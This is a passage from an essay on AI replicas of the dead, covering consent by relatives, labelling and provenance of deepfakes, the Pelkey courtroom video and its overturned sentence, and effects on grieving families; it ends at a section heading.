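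The advertisement therefore depends almost entirely on proxy consent. According to the same essay, a great-nephew who had known Garbo told the Guardian that he found the replica touching. He is well placed to judge whether the mannerisms are right, but his reaction doesn't show that she would have agreed to it. The replica also says it is "back for my last" film, while Orfanidou (2026) reports in *Η Γκρέτα Γκάρμπο «επιστρέφει» 36 χρόνια μετά τον θάνατό της* that her heirs don't rule out a return to the cinema. The line is a harmless joke, but it gives Garbo words she never said and that her heirs may prove false.

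No public interest fills the gap. A living actor could explain the merits of low-friction bearings just as well.

In a documentary about Garbo, the narrator, actress Noomi Rapace, instead reads Garbo's own words, according to Embankment Films' *Noomi Rapace to EP, Narrate Greta Garbo Bio-Doc* (2024). This avoids inventing opinions for her, but it doesn't necessarily respect her privacy more, because a real private remark could expose more of her than a scripted line about bearings. A requester who wants to honour a private person has to consider both whether the words are invented and how much they reveal.

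### Why relatives are imperfect proxies

Relatives usually knew the dead person best and have the strongest reasons to care. But grief can make it hard to separate their own wishes from the dead person's. Stacey Wales, who scripted the courtroom video of her brother Christopher Pelkey, said at a panel O'Grady reported on that she had wanted the maximum sentence. She also knew the danger of confusing her wishes with his, and left out anything she wasn't sure he would say. She didn't have the replica forgive the killer or ask for a particular sentence.

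Even so, Spitale and Germani describe the replica as addressing the courtroom and the shooter "with forgiving words". A writer can be careful with each sentence and still not control what listeners take from the whole. The trial judge sentenced the shooter to ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for.

Heirs who can license a likeness have a financial reason to consent, whatever the subject wanted. Interactive replicas could strengthen that incentive. CU Boulder, describing the work of its researcher Jed Brubaker, mentions replicas that might write new songs and earn royalties for the family. The family may still be right about the subject's wishes, but when they stand to profit, their word needs some support, such as a letter or the recollection of a friend who won't be paid.

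Relatives also disagree. One son may find a talking replica of his mother comforting while the other can't bear to be in the room with it. The legal next of kin may be a husband the subject was trying to leave. Heirs in some places hold legal rights over a likeness, and OpenAI has let estates opt dead people out of its video tool, but the person in charge of the estate may not be the one the subject trusted.

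The last difficulty is how far a relative's authority extends. A widow who owns the family albums can lend a photograph to a newspaper, but that doesn't mean she can say what her husband would have thought of an election held after his death. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for their family to read their diary but not for an AI system to use it to make new statements in their name. The more a replica says that the subject never said, the less a relative's authority over keepsakes can justify it.

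There is reason to give a relative's refusal more weight than a relative's consent, at least for public replicas. A mistaken refusal prevents one video from being made, while mistaken consent lets the public hear a dead person say something he would have hated. The balance is less clear for private replicas, because an estranged brother who refuses may deprive a daughter of a message that only she would hear.

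### Permission after the replica exists

Shi and DiFranzo, computer scientists at Lehigh University, argue that the common view of consent, as something given once before anyone makes the replica, is too narrow. They propose "relational authority", in which authority over a replica is shared among people, records, companies and audiences. This authority shifts as the replica changes or spreads, and others should be able to trace it at each stage.

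Bommer's case shows why they think so. He consented about as clearly as anyone can. But his wife wasn't sure she would use the replica after his death, and its answers depended on a company's software and outside language models. If the company changes the model, the replica may say things Bommer had no chance to consider.

Spreading a replica also affects people nobody asked. In March 2024, synthetic videos of dead Chinese celebrities circulated on short-video platforms, including one of the singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family and he wanted the video removed. According to later reports, the content was taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not verify that it was gone from every platform.

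They propose that people in the father's position should have *standing*, meaning a right to have their objection heard, the evidence preserved and the decision explained. Standing isn't a veto, which is sensible because a veto would always let the most hostile relative win, but this leaves the hardest disputes open. If two siblings with equal claims disagree, somebody still has to choose between them after a good procedure has heard both.

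Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 systems to find out what companies tell the public about these matters. Fifty-three dealt with dead people and 17 with dead pets. The other 23 were tools for copying a personality, voice or likeness that might later serve the same purpose. The researchers read public pages such as terms, help centres and price lists, and marked information as "thin" when it was absent, ambiguous, generic or dependent on the requester's own word.

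Of the 93 systems, 82 gave little information about consent or authority, 82 gave little about how to object or seek redress, and 77 gave little about deletion or export. In 53 systems, the only sign that the subject had agreed was the uploader's assertion, and in another 12 the position was unclear. Only 11 systems described a clear process for reporting impersonation or getting material taken down. Most of the rest offered a general report form or an email address, which leaves a worried relative with little idea whether anyone will pause the replica while investigating her complaint.

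The 82 systems with thin consent information include all 24 static memorial sites in the sample, which mostly display photos and text and are less likely to invent speech. But 27 of the 29 services that offer more active replicas of dead people also had thin consent information.

The audit's researchers didn't open accounts, test deletion or send complaints, so a company with good private procedures and poor public pages would count as thin. They searched mainly in English, which leaves out much of the market in China and South Korea, and one person did most of the coding. They marked 20 systems as low-confidence, but consent information was thin in 64 of the other 73, nearly the same proportion as in the full set. The figures describe what an outsider can find out, which may be all that a relative without an account can learn.

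### What the public accepts

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in an online survey experiment about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, audio and video. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this was on a five-point scale, first without knowing Catherine's wishes and then supposing her parents had agreed. They also said how they would feel in Catherine's place and in her parents' place. Finally, a randomly chosen half learned that Catherine had agreed to such a use while alive, and the rest that she had refused.

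| Situation | Acceptable or agree | Neutral | Unacceptable or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes unknown | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents agree | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| Catherine had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Respondent imagines being Catherine | 27.9% | 13.5% | 58.6% |
| Respondent imagines being her parent | 16.7% | 17.1% | 66.2% |

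Catherine's own decision mattered far more to respondents than her parents' did. Parental consent raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points, but most respondents still objected. A quarter objected even when Catherine had agreed.

The study also compared two default rules. Under an *opt-in* rule, nobody may make a replica unless the subject agreed while alive. Under an *opt-out* rule, anyone may unless the subject refused. People who care only a little will never make the effort to record a wish, so the default determines what happens to them. An opt-in rule also requires fewer people to act, because only those who agree must record a wish, and 28 per cent of respondents would agree while 59 per cent would refuse.

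Suppose that only half of the people who would welcome a replica, and half of those who would refuse one, ever record their wishes. Out of 100 people, an opt-in rule would then prevent about 14 wanted replicas, while an opt-out rule would allow about 29 unwanted ones. The study tentatively favoured opt-in.

That conclusion depends on how much other people gain. The study's model includes the benefit to relatives, but the study describes large gains from a replica the subject would have disliked as unrealistic. A bereaved daughter might gain that much. The model also leaves out everyone else, including witnesses, future victims and the rest of the public, so it can't show whether police should have an exception.

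The experiment also had a small sample and no control group that completed the survey without learning Catherine's wishes. A virtual android that recreates someone's way of thinking is very different from a one-minute film with a fixed script, so people who dislike the android might still accept the film.

A larger American study suggests that purpose also matters. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) reports a nationwide survey in which the public broadly supported educational uses and memorials controlled by the family, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial or political uses, even by relatives. On that evidence, most Americans would probably dislike the Garbo advertisement despite her family's approval, and might accept Request B, the museum portrait.

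The two groups answered different questions, which may explain why their results look inconsistent. Only 27 per cent of the first group accepted a replica to which the parents had agreed, but in that case Catherine's friends wanted the replica and her parents merely consented. Arbel and Lopez were describing memorials that the family controls. People may care as much about who controls a replica as about who consents to it.

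*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* recommends that courts allow family memorials and educational uses unless someone shows a reason not to, and bar all other uses without the subject's explicit consent. The rule would protect a subject like Garbo. It would also bar Request A unless a court treated a police appeal as a kind of memorial, which seems a strained reading. Police appeals need their own category, and neither survey measured public opinion of them.

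Laskor, Owen and Charlesworth interviewed 69 stakeholders for *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* and found a widespread view that replicas of the dead need governance. The interviews show some demand for rules, but not which rule the wider public would choose.

### What a consent record should state

Signing the sentence "I agree to the use of his likeness" would settle almost none of these problems. A usable consent record has to be specific enough for someone to notice when the replica goes beyond it. For Request A, the record might look like this.

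| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who agrees | Both parents, by name. The teenager left no known wishes. |
| Scope | One scripted video for this appeal, using three listed photographs and one voice clip. No other use. |
| Script | The exact words, with sketches of the clothes, setting and gestures. Any change needs fresh agreement. |
| Audience | The police website, regional television and online advertisements. Friends and teachers hear about it first. |
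| Duration | Six months, or until someone is charged if that is sooner. |
| Who may object | Any close relative or carer. An officer outside the investigation replies within two days, and the police pause the film meanwhile. |
| How to withdraw | Either parent can telephone or write. The police take down the film, ask others to do the same, and delete the voice model. |

The entry for the script includes pictures because of cases like the Amsterdam hologram. The audience entry deals with a problem that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska raise in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, which distinguishes between the person whose data goes into a replica, the person who holds the data afterwards, and the person who encounters the replica. The teenager's best friend belongs to the last group, and shouldn't first encounter the replica between advertisements.

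Before anyone signs, the police should explain frankly that if consent is withdrawn, they can delete their own copies but can't recall a film that strangers have downloaded. If there is a dispute, they should keep one sealed copy, since Shi and DiFranzo point out that deletion can destroy the evidence that the person objecting needs.

An interactive replica has no finished script to approve, so the estate of the painter in Request B could instead approve the list of sources, the subjects the replica must not discuss, and what it does when the sources contain no answer. The estate should test the replica with difficult questions before the opening, and again whenever the museum changes the underlying model. If permission expired after a fixed period, perhaps two years, the museum would have to ask again, and by then the estate would have heard what visitors get the replica to say.

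Request D needs much less. The daughter could write down that the message is for her alone, which recordings she used, and that she will ask her brother before playing it to anyone else.

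## Does a label stop a replica from misleading people?

A consent record protects the person in the film but not a stranger who comes across it, for whom the usual safeguard is a label. The European Union's AI Act requires deepfakes to be labelled, and the Rotterdam police took a step towards labelling their film of Sedar Soares by telling the press how they had made it.

A replica can mislead a viewer in three ways. A *footage error* is believing that a camera recorded the subject saying or doing what the replica shows. An *attribution error* is believing that the subject held the views the replica expresses. A *weight error* is giving the message more weight than it would get if its real author delivered it.

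In Request A, the police appeal, hardly anyone will make a footage error, because a murdered teenager can't have filmed an appeal about his own murder. Viewers may more easily make an attribution error and conclude that he would have wanted his friends to talk to the police, when a detective wrote the line and nobody knows what he wanted. The film also depends on something like a weight error, since the police hope that a witness who has ignored detectives for years will listen to the victim.

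A replica's extra weight isn't always bad. If the witness gives a true account and is later glad she did, the replica has hardly wronged her. The extra weight is much worse when it harms somebody else, such as a defendant awaiting sentence.

A label reading "AI-generated" directly addresses the footage error. It prevents the attribution error only if the viewer then asks who wrote the words. It may not reduce the weight error at all, because people can know exactly who wrote a speech and still respond to the face that delivers it.

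### Viewers who believe the warning

Viewers can't be relied on to spot replicas themselves. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people tried to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6 per cent succeeded, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who are told the videos are fake. They made their own deepfakes, so no participant could have seen them before, and ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people.

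In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

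Zero is the sensible answer for anyone who knows the video is fake, because a fabricated confession is no evidence either way. In the first experiment, the control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87. That difference is nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and psychologists usually call a gap above 0.8 standard deviations large. Of the 75 people warned, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

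The second experiment added groups who received no warning, groups who read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and groups who saw a real version of the scene. The third replaced Carter with a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
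|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figure was 10.4 per cent in the second experiment's control group. Each group in the table had between 34 and 60 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but deepfakes of two very different people gave similar results.

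In the second experiment, the warning reduced the deepfake's effect by a little over 60 per cent. Participants who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average guilt rating 2.43 points higher than the control group's, while those who were warned gave one 0.91 points higher.

In the second experiment, 28 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning called it a deepfake. Twelve of them mentioned the warning as a reason, while 20 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. As the software improves and the flaws disappear, viewers will have only the warning to rely on, and many don't seem to trust it much.

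Clark and Lewandowsky raise a good objection to their own result. Carter is an invented official, so someone who reads about him and then sees a single video of him may assume that, in the story, he took the money. The experiments can't fully separate this judgement about the plot from a real mistake.

It is also unclear how much the video contributed, because no group read the same confession as plain text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) made this kind of comparison by presenting 443 people with fabricated political scandals as deepfake video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20 per cent, but they weren't consistently more effective than the text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us* (2025), a review of 22 studies, found the early evidence inconclusive on whether video has any special effect, partly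 because many experiments didn't compare the deepfake with anything. Perhaps invented testimony keeps influencing people in any form, including a written script.

### The fake speaker's reputation

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, came closer to measuring the weight error. They ran two experiments about a fictional hit-and-run, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing that didn't identify the driver. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving. Half of these viewers first read a warning that the clip was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false", which is blunter than a museum label would be.

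Warned viewers blamed Whittaker less than unwarned viewers did, but more than people who had seen no clip. After accounting for the other factors tested, the warning explained 12.6 per cent of the remaining variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Taking the warned and unwarned groups together, participants blamed Whittaker more after the flattering introduction. The woman's reputation shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the clip is fake, because she saw nothing in either case. The warning and the fraud convictions combined cut the clip's effect by only about half.

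Institutions replicate people that audiences will listen to, such as a murdered teenager or a famous painter, and audiences may keep listening after they have read the label.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning discredits the only accusation without offering another culprit, and that people prefer a doubtful explanation to none. In an unsolved murder, police have no other culprit to name, so their script should contain no hint about who did it. Otherwise, some viewers would remember the suspicion and forget that a detective had written it.

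### Milder claims and fuller explanations

Labels have also had modest effects on how people respond to ordinary social media posts. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11. The larger drop in belief would move someone from the median to about the 40th percentile. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers labelled an article for half of a sample designed to represent British adults. They found that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

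Labels may have even less effect on arguments. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who were told that an AI or a human expert had written the message, 92 per cent believed the label, but neither label significantly affected how much they changed their minds.

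Accepting a good argument from a machine can be reasonable, so this result shows less about deception than the fake confessions do. It does suggest that campaigners have little reason to fear that labeling a replica will weaken their argument, but also that the label may not make audiences more critical.

A full explanation afterwards may work better than a label. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* followed up with 300 people who had been debriefed and found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which standard fact-checks failed to undo all the damage to a candidate. An explanation also has to reach the people who saw the replica. A museum can explain at the exit which sentences the painter really said, but the police have little chance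 of reaching someone who has already scrolled to the next video.

### Wording and placement

A label's wording affects what people infer about the maker's motives. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The Rotterdam police were candid in calling their film a deepfake, but the word may have made some people more suspicious of it than was warranted.

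Neither term identifies who wrote the script. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes labels about a message's origin from warnings about its accuracy, but a replica needs a third kind of notice, about authorship. For Request A it could read: "Detectives wrote these words and his parents approved them. He never said them." Viewers could then judge the message as one from the police. We can only guess how much this would help, because the warnings in the fake-confession and hit-and-run experiments didn't name an author.

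General notices are a bad idea. In the second experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, reminding people that deepfakes exist didn't make them any more likely to recognise the deepfake, but it lowered the average guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A sign at a museum entrance saying that some exhibits use AI could therefore make visitors doubt the genuine interview without helping them recognise that the talking painter beside it is a replica.

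Labelling only the replica also has a drawback, because people find unlabelled items more credible when others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this *implied truth effect* persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a related experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but made people readier to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The labels also made people doubt true claims with labelled AI pictures.

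For Request B, the museum portrait, the museum should probably label everything. The genuine interview needs a date and a source, the replica needs a notice about who or what supplies its words, and a dramatic reconstruction by an actor needs a notice too. The replica's notice should stay beside its face, because a visitor who read a wall panel on the way in may not be thinking about it ten minutes later when the replica gives an opinion.

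### A replica in court

The courtroom video of Christopher Pelkey carried an unusually clear label. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in Arizona in 2021. A court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, collected 48 statements from people who had known him but struggled to write her own. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales hadn't forgiven Horcasitas but could hear her brother's voice in her head forgiving him. She wrote a script for Pelkey, which her husband and his business partner animated from a funeral photo and a video of about four and a half minutes. They removed the sunglasses from Pelkey's hat, trimmed his beard and added a laugh.

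Wales played the video on 1 May 2025, after the other speakers had finished. It lasted nearly four minutes and mixed the replica with real footage of Pelkey. The replica introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI", so nobody listening could have mistaken it for real footage. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and said it believed in forgiveness "and in God who forgives".

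Wales had limited the replica's statement to a general belief in forgiveness. Martinson (2025) reports in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* that Wales thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas but believed only he could make that choice.

Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI", called it genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", although the script was deliberately written to leave open whether Pelkey forgave him. Lang also told the family that they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it". He treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own even though he knew, at least as he said those words, that he had heard the sister's view of her brother.

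At the time, Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, expected the replica to have a more limited impact because the audience was a judge and not a jury, Kim reports. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that the court could not have known what Pelkey would have thought after being shot. She said Wales could have told the judge that her brother believed in forgiveness, or had the replica read something he had written. Either would have given the judge much the same evidence about Pelkey's character without inventing a reaction to his own death.

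### Did the video lengthen the sentence?

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* repeats a local television report that the sentence was one year more than prosecutors sought. The account based on the opinion is probably more reliable, but on either account Lang went above the prosecution's figure, as he said himself.

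Ten and a half years was the standard term for the offence. It was also the longest Lang could impose, because Arizona judges can exceed the standard term only if prosecutors allege aggravating factors, and here they hadn't.

The total sentence is less clear. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which he received more than two years. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences consecutively, but Lang let him serve them at the same time. According to the defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, this made the total prison time shorter than the State had requested.

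Lamm thinks the video lengthened the sentence by cancelling out his client's remorse and clean record in the judge's mind, although a message of forgiveness should, if anything, have shortened it. Perhaps Pelkey seemed so forgiving that the judge admired him more and therefore thought the killing worse. Or the ten speakers and nearly fifty written statements might have led to ten and a half years even without the video.

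### State v. Horcasitas

Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours. He hadn't objected when Wales played the video, so the Arizona Court of Appeals could step in only for fundamental error, which is harder to show than an ordinary mistake.

Horcasitas, the defendant, argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that its realism made words Pelkey never spoke seem more authoritative and authentic. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, attributes the quoted phrase to the court, but Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion attributes it to Horcasitas.

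Prosecutors replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what a close sister believed her brother would have said and matched something he had written. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), they and the family also relied on the label, arguing that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and was no different from other videos at such hearings.

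On 30 September 2026 the three judges upheld the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing. They found the video unreliable because it presented the sister's "imaginings" as the victim's own thoughts. They wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim himself would say. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it played a part and made the hearing fundamentally unfair.

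They compared it with *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court case about the murder of a police officer. The sentencing evidence in that case included photographs of the officer's children at his graveside, which the court thought came close to the limit. The Horcasitas judges held that the AI video "crossed that line". The graveside photographs were painful, but they showed a real scene. The judges also accepted the real footage of Pelkey inside the video, so they weren't objecting simply because the family had moved the judge.

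The judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, takes them to mean that disclosing that the video was artificial didn't fix the error of attributing the sister's words to her brother.

The judges' criticism can be read more narrowly, because they were referring to a line in which the replica called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey. That line contradicted the video's own label. A more modest script might have avoided that particular criticism, but it would still have attributed imagined thoughts to the victim, so a family planning such a video would be unwise to rely on better wording.

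Wales told 404 Media that the family respects the ruling. She stressed that no jury saw the video and that she made it only after the guilty verdict. She also stressed that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. Wales also compared AI video with photography, which took American courts years to accept.

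She is now prepared to read the same script aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." Gault reports that Lang will do the resentencing, so the same judge may hear the same words without the face. Because he has already seen the video, his decision wouldn't be a clean test of its effect. By early October the hearing had no firm date.

### After the clip leaves the room

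A few days after the first hearing, Wales posted the video on YouTube. The AI notice comes at the start, so anyone can remove it by cutting the clip to begin where the replica addresses Horcasitas.

Most visible labels can be lost or removed. A caption belongs to the post, so it disappears when someone saves the file. Text along the bottom edge is easy to crop out. Text across the middle is harder to remove, but families and museums tend to dislike it because it obscures the image. For audio, the gun-control campaign *The Shotline* used a better method and wrote the disclosure into the speech itself.

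To create a provenance record, a program exporting a video computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The program combines the hash with details of how the video was made and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record is genuine and belongs to that file.

This makes a record hard to forge but doesn't stop people from removing it. Websites often discard the record when they compress an upload, and filming a screen with a phone produces a new file without it. A video without a record could be an old family film, a replica from software that doesn't make records, or a replica whose record somebody removed.

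A *watermark* is a faint pattern that the generating software puts into the picture or sound itself. A detector designed for the pattern can find it even when people can't see or hear it. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive compression and moderate cropping that would destroy an attached record. Heavy editing or running the video through another AI model can erase it. A watermark can also carry an identifying number, which a platform can use to look up a stored copy of a missing record.

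Most viewers never run a detector, so they benefit only if the site showing the video checks it and displays a notice. Even then, the notice usually describes how the file was made. A valid record that the Rotterdam police made the Soares film wouldn't show whether Sedar would have agreed with it, and it might even add to the film's authority.

For a public replica, a requester should combine an on-screen notice throughout, a spoken notice near the most quotable line, a watermark and a provenance record. The requester should also keep the original on a permanent web page with the full script and its authors' names. This won't stop someone determined to deceive, but a journalist who finds a suspicious clip can compare it with the original.

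### Archives

People may encounter a replica long after everyone involved has forgotten how it was made. The Greta Garbo in SKF's advertisement is easy to identify as a replica while newspapers are writing about it. But a still from the advertisement, saved under her name in a picture library, could puzzle a film historian thirty years from now.

Interactive replicas create a larger problem because they produce so many sentences. Suppose the replica of the painter in Request B answers 200 questions a day for 300 days a year. In two years it will have given 120,000 answers, probably far more than the painter ever gave to interviewers. Visitors will film the best ones. A student may quote one in an essay, and a company building another replica of the same painter may collect the essay as source material. The second replica could then repeat an opinion that began with the first, and the opinion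 would appear to have independent support.

A replica's most convincing inventions are the most likely to mislead people. A Theodore Roosevelt replica that talked about smartphones would fool nobody. But if someone transcribes the museum replica's line about newspapers being his bully pulpit, a reader has little reason to doubt that Roosevelt said it.

Museums can reduce the risk by storing generated answers apart from historical material and stating in the text of each answer that it was generated, since a label there is less likely to be lost in copying. They should log every answer with the date and model version so that researchers can trace suspicious quotations. They also shouldn't add a replica's earlier answers to the collection it searches.

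### Real footage that people call fake

Replicas can also make people doubt things that really happened. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* explains the *liar's dividend*, which is the advantage somebody gains by dismissing genuine footage as a deepfake. In January 2021, for instance, supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the 2020 election was a deepfake.

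In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, some participants saw a real video with a false warning that it was a deepfake. With the warning, the share who relied on an official's real confession to judge him guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. For an influencer, the share fell only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent, and the average guilt rating didn't change significantly. A false claim that a video is fake can therefore help a guilty person, but it doesn't always work, and most participants still relied on the official's real confession.

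Police forces have more to lose than museums do. A force that has released a video of a replica of a victim speaking may later release genuine security-camera footage of a suspect. The suspect's lawyer can then point out that the force makes realistic videos of things that never happened. The label on the earlier video is a partial answer, since it shows that the force discloses what it fabricates. A stronger answer is to attach provenance records to genuine footage from the moment of recording and to keep the unit that makes replicas away from the evidence store.

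Detectors offer less protection than people may expect, because they miss some fakes and flag some genuine videos. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand genuine videos, a Holocaust archive of 200,000 genuine recordings would contain about 200 that a denier could present as fakes. The archive's staff would need the original tapes and their history to show that those recordings are real, and shouldn't treat a detector's result as conclusive.

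### Trust in the institution

Some evidence, mainly from news, suggests that synthetic images make audiences trust an organisation less. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which generated news images reduced trust in the organisation compared with photographs. People reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a disclaimer with no reason, but even with a good reason, they trusted it less than when it used photographs. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes similar research by Toff and Simon, whose participants trusted news less when it carried an AI label.

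A label's effect may depend on what else the audience expects to see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some of them. The supposed AI profiles lost trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Most institutions that make replicas will also present a mixture, as when a police website shows a replica next to real photographs of missing people or a museum hangs one among real paintings.

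Applying this to police forces involves some guesswork. A generated newspaper photograph breaks people's expectation that it shows what happened, whereas nobody expects a dead boy's appeal to be a recording. A family's visible support might also make viewers more forgiving. But distrust may do more harm to a police force, which could lose witnesses in unrelated cases, than to a newspaper, which would lose readers.

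The charity in Request C would have more trouble explaining itself than Li and Lu's news organisations. A charity that generates an anonymous child's face can truthfully say that it is protecting a real child's privacy. Request C uses the name and likeness of a real child who died, so the charity can't say that, and "it raises more money" is close to the explanation that people liked least.

A police force that splits its online audience between a replica and an ordinary appeal could cheaply measure the replica's effect on trust. A week later, it could show both groups the same genuine security-camera footage from another case and ask whether they believed it and whether they would call the police if they recognised the man in it. If people who had seen the replica were more likely to say no, the force would have to weigh those lost witnesses against any extra tips the replica brought in.

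## Do replicas of the dead help or harm the bereaved?

Request D, the message in a dead father's voice, would not mislead the public, because only the daughter who wants it would hear it. Her father's wishes still matter, but the main question is whether the message would be good for her.

### Two views of grief

In 1996 the grief researchers Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that mourners don't need to cut their ties to the dead. They held that people normally keep *continuing bonds*, which can be part of healthy mourning. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these bonds, such as keeping clothes, sensing the dead person nearby or holding imagined conversations. A bond can help someone say goodbye or settle unfinished business, but many mourners hide theirs because they expect others to think it unhealthy.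 Spitale and Germani cite a study in which nearly 96 per cent of people kept up a bond through, for example, dreams or talking at a grave. On this view, the daughter is using a new tool to keep an ordinary kind of bond.

Other clinicians worry about *prolonged grief disorder*, in which severe grief persists and interferes with daily life. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual requires at least six months of symptoms and the American manual twelve, and the distress must exceed what is expected in the patient's culture. According to Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues (2024) in *The Sound of Grief*, one possible sign is an excessive need to see, touch, hear or smell things that bring the dead person closer. A cloned voice is such a thing, and they fear that a made-to-order conversation would console a mourner briefly while helping her deny the loss, especially if she was already insecure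 in her close relationships.

*Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, by Eisma, de Lang and colleagues, examines a related theory that people with prolonged grief disorder seek out reminders of the person who died while avoiding reminders of the death. A replica of a dead father's voice chatting about the weather could do both. But a link between symptoms and seeking closeness doesn't show which causes which, since people who are grieving badly may want the voice more.

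Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's *dual-process model* makes the two views easier to reconcile. They think that healthy mourners move back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives, and that trouble comes from getting stuck in one of the two. So the same voice message could be harmless for a woman who plays it on Sunday and goes to work on Monday, but bad for one who has stopped going out.

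How the father died may matter too. According to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, about 9.8 per cent of people develop the disorder after a natural death, but 49 per cent do after a traumatic one such as an accident, suicide or killing. If the daughter's father died of natural causes, refusing everyone like her would turn away about nine people who won't develop the disorder for each one who will, assuming that people who ask for a dead parent's voice are typical, which they may not be. The parents in Request A, the police appeal, belong to the higher-risk group, and they would see their murdered child speak in a film they couldn't easily avoid.

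### Joshua Barbeau and Project December

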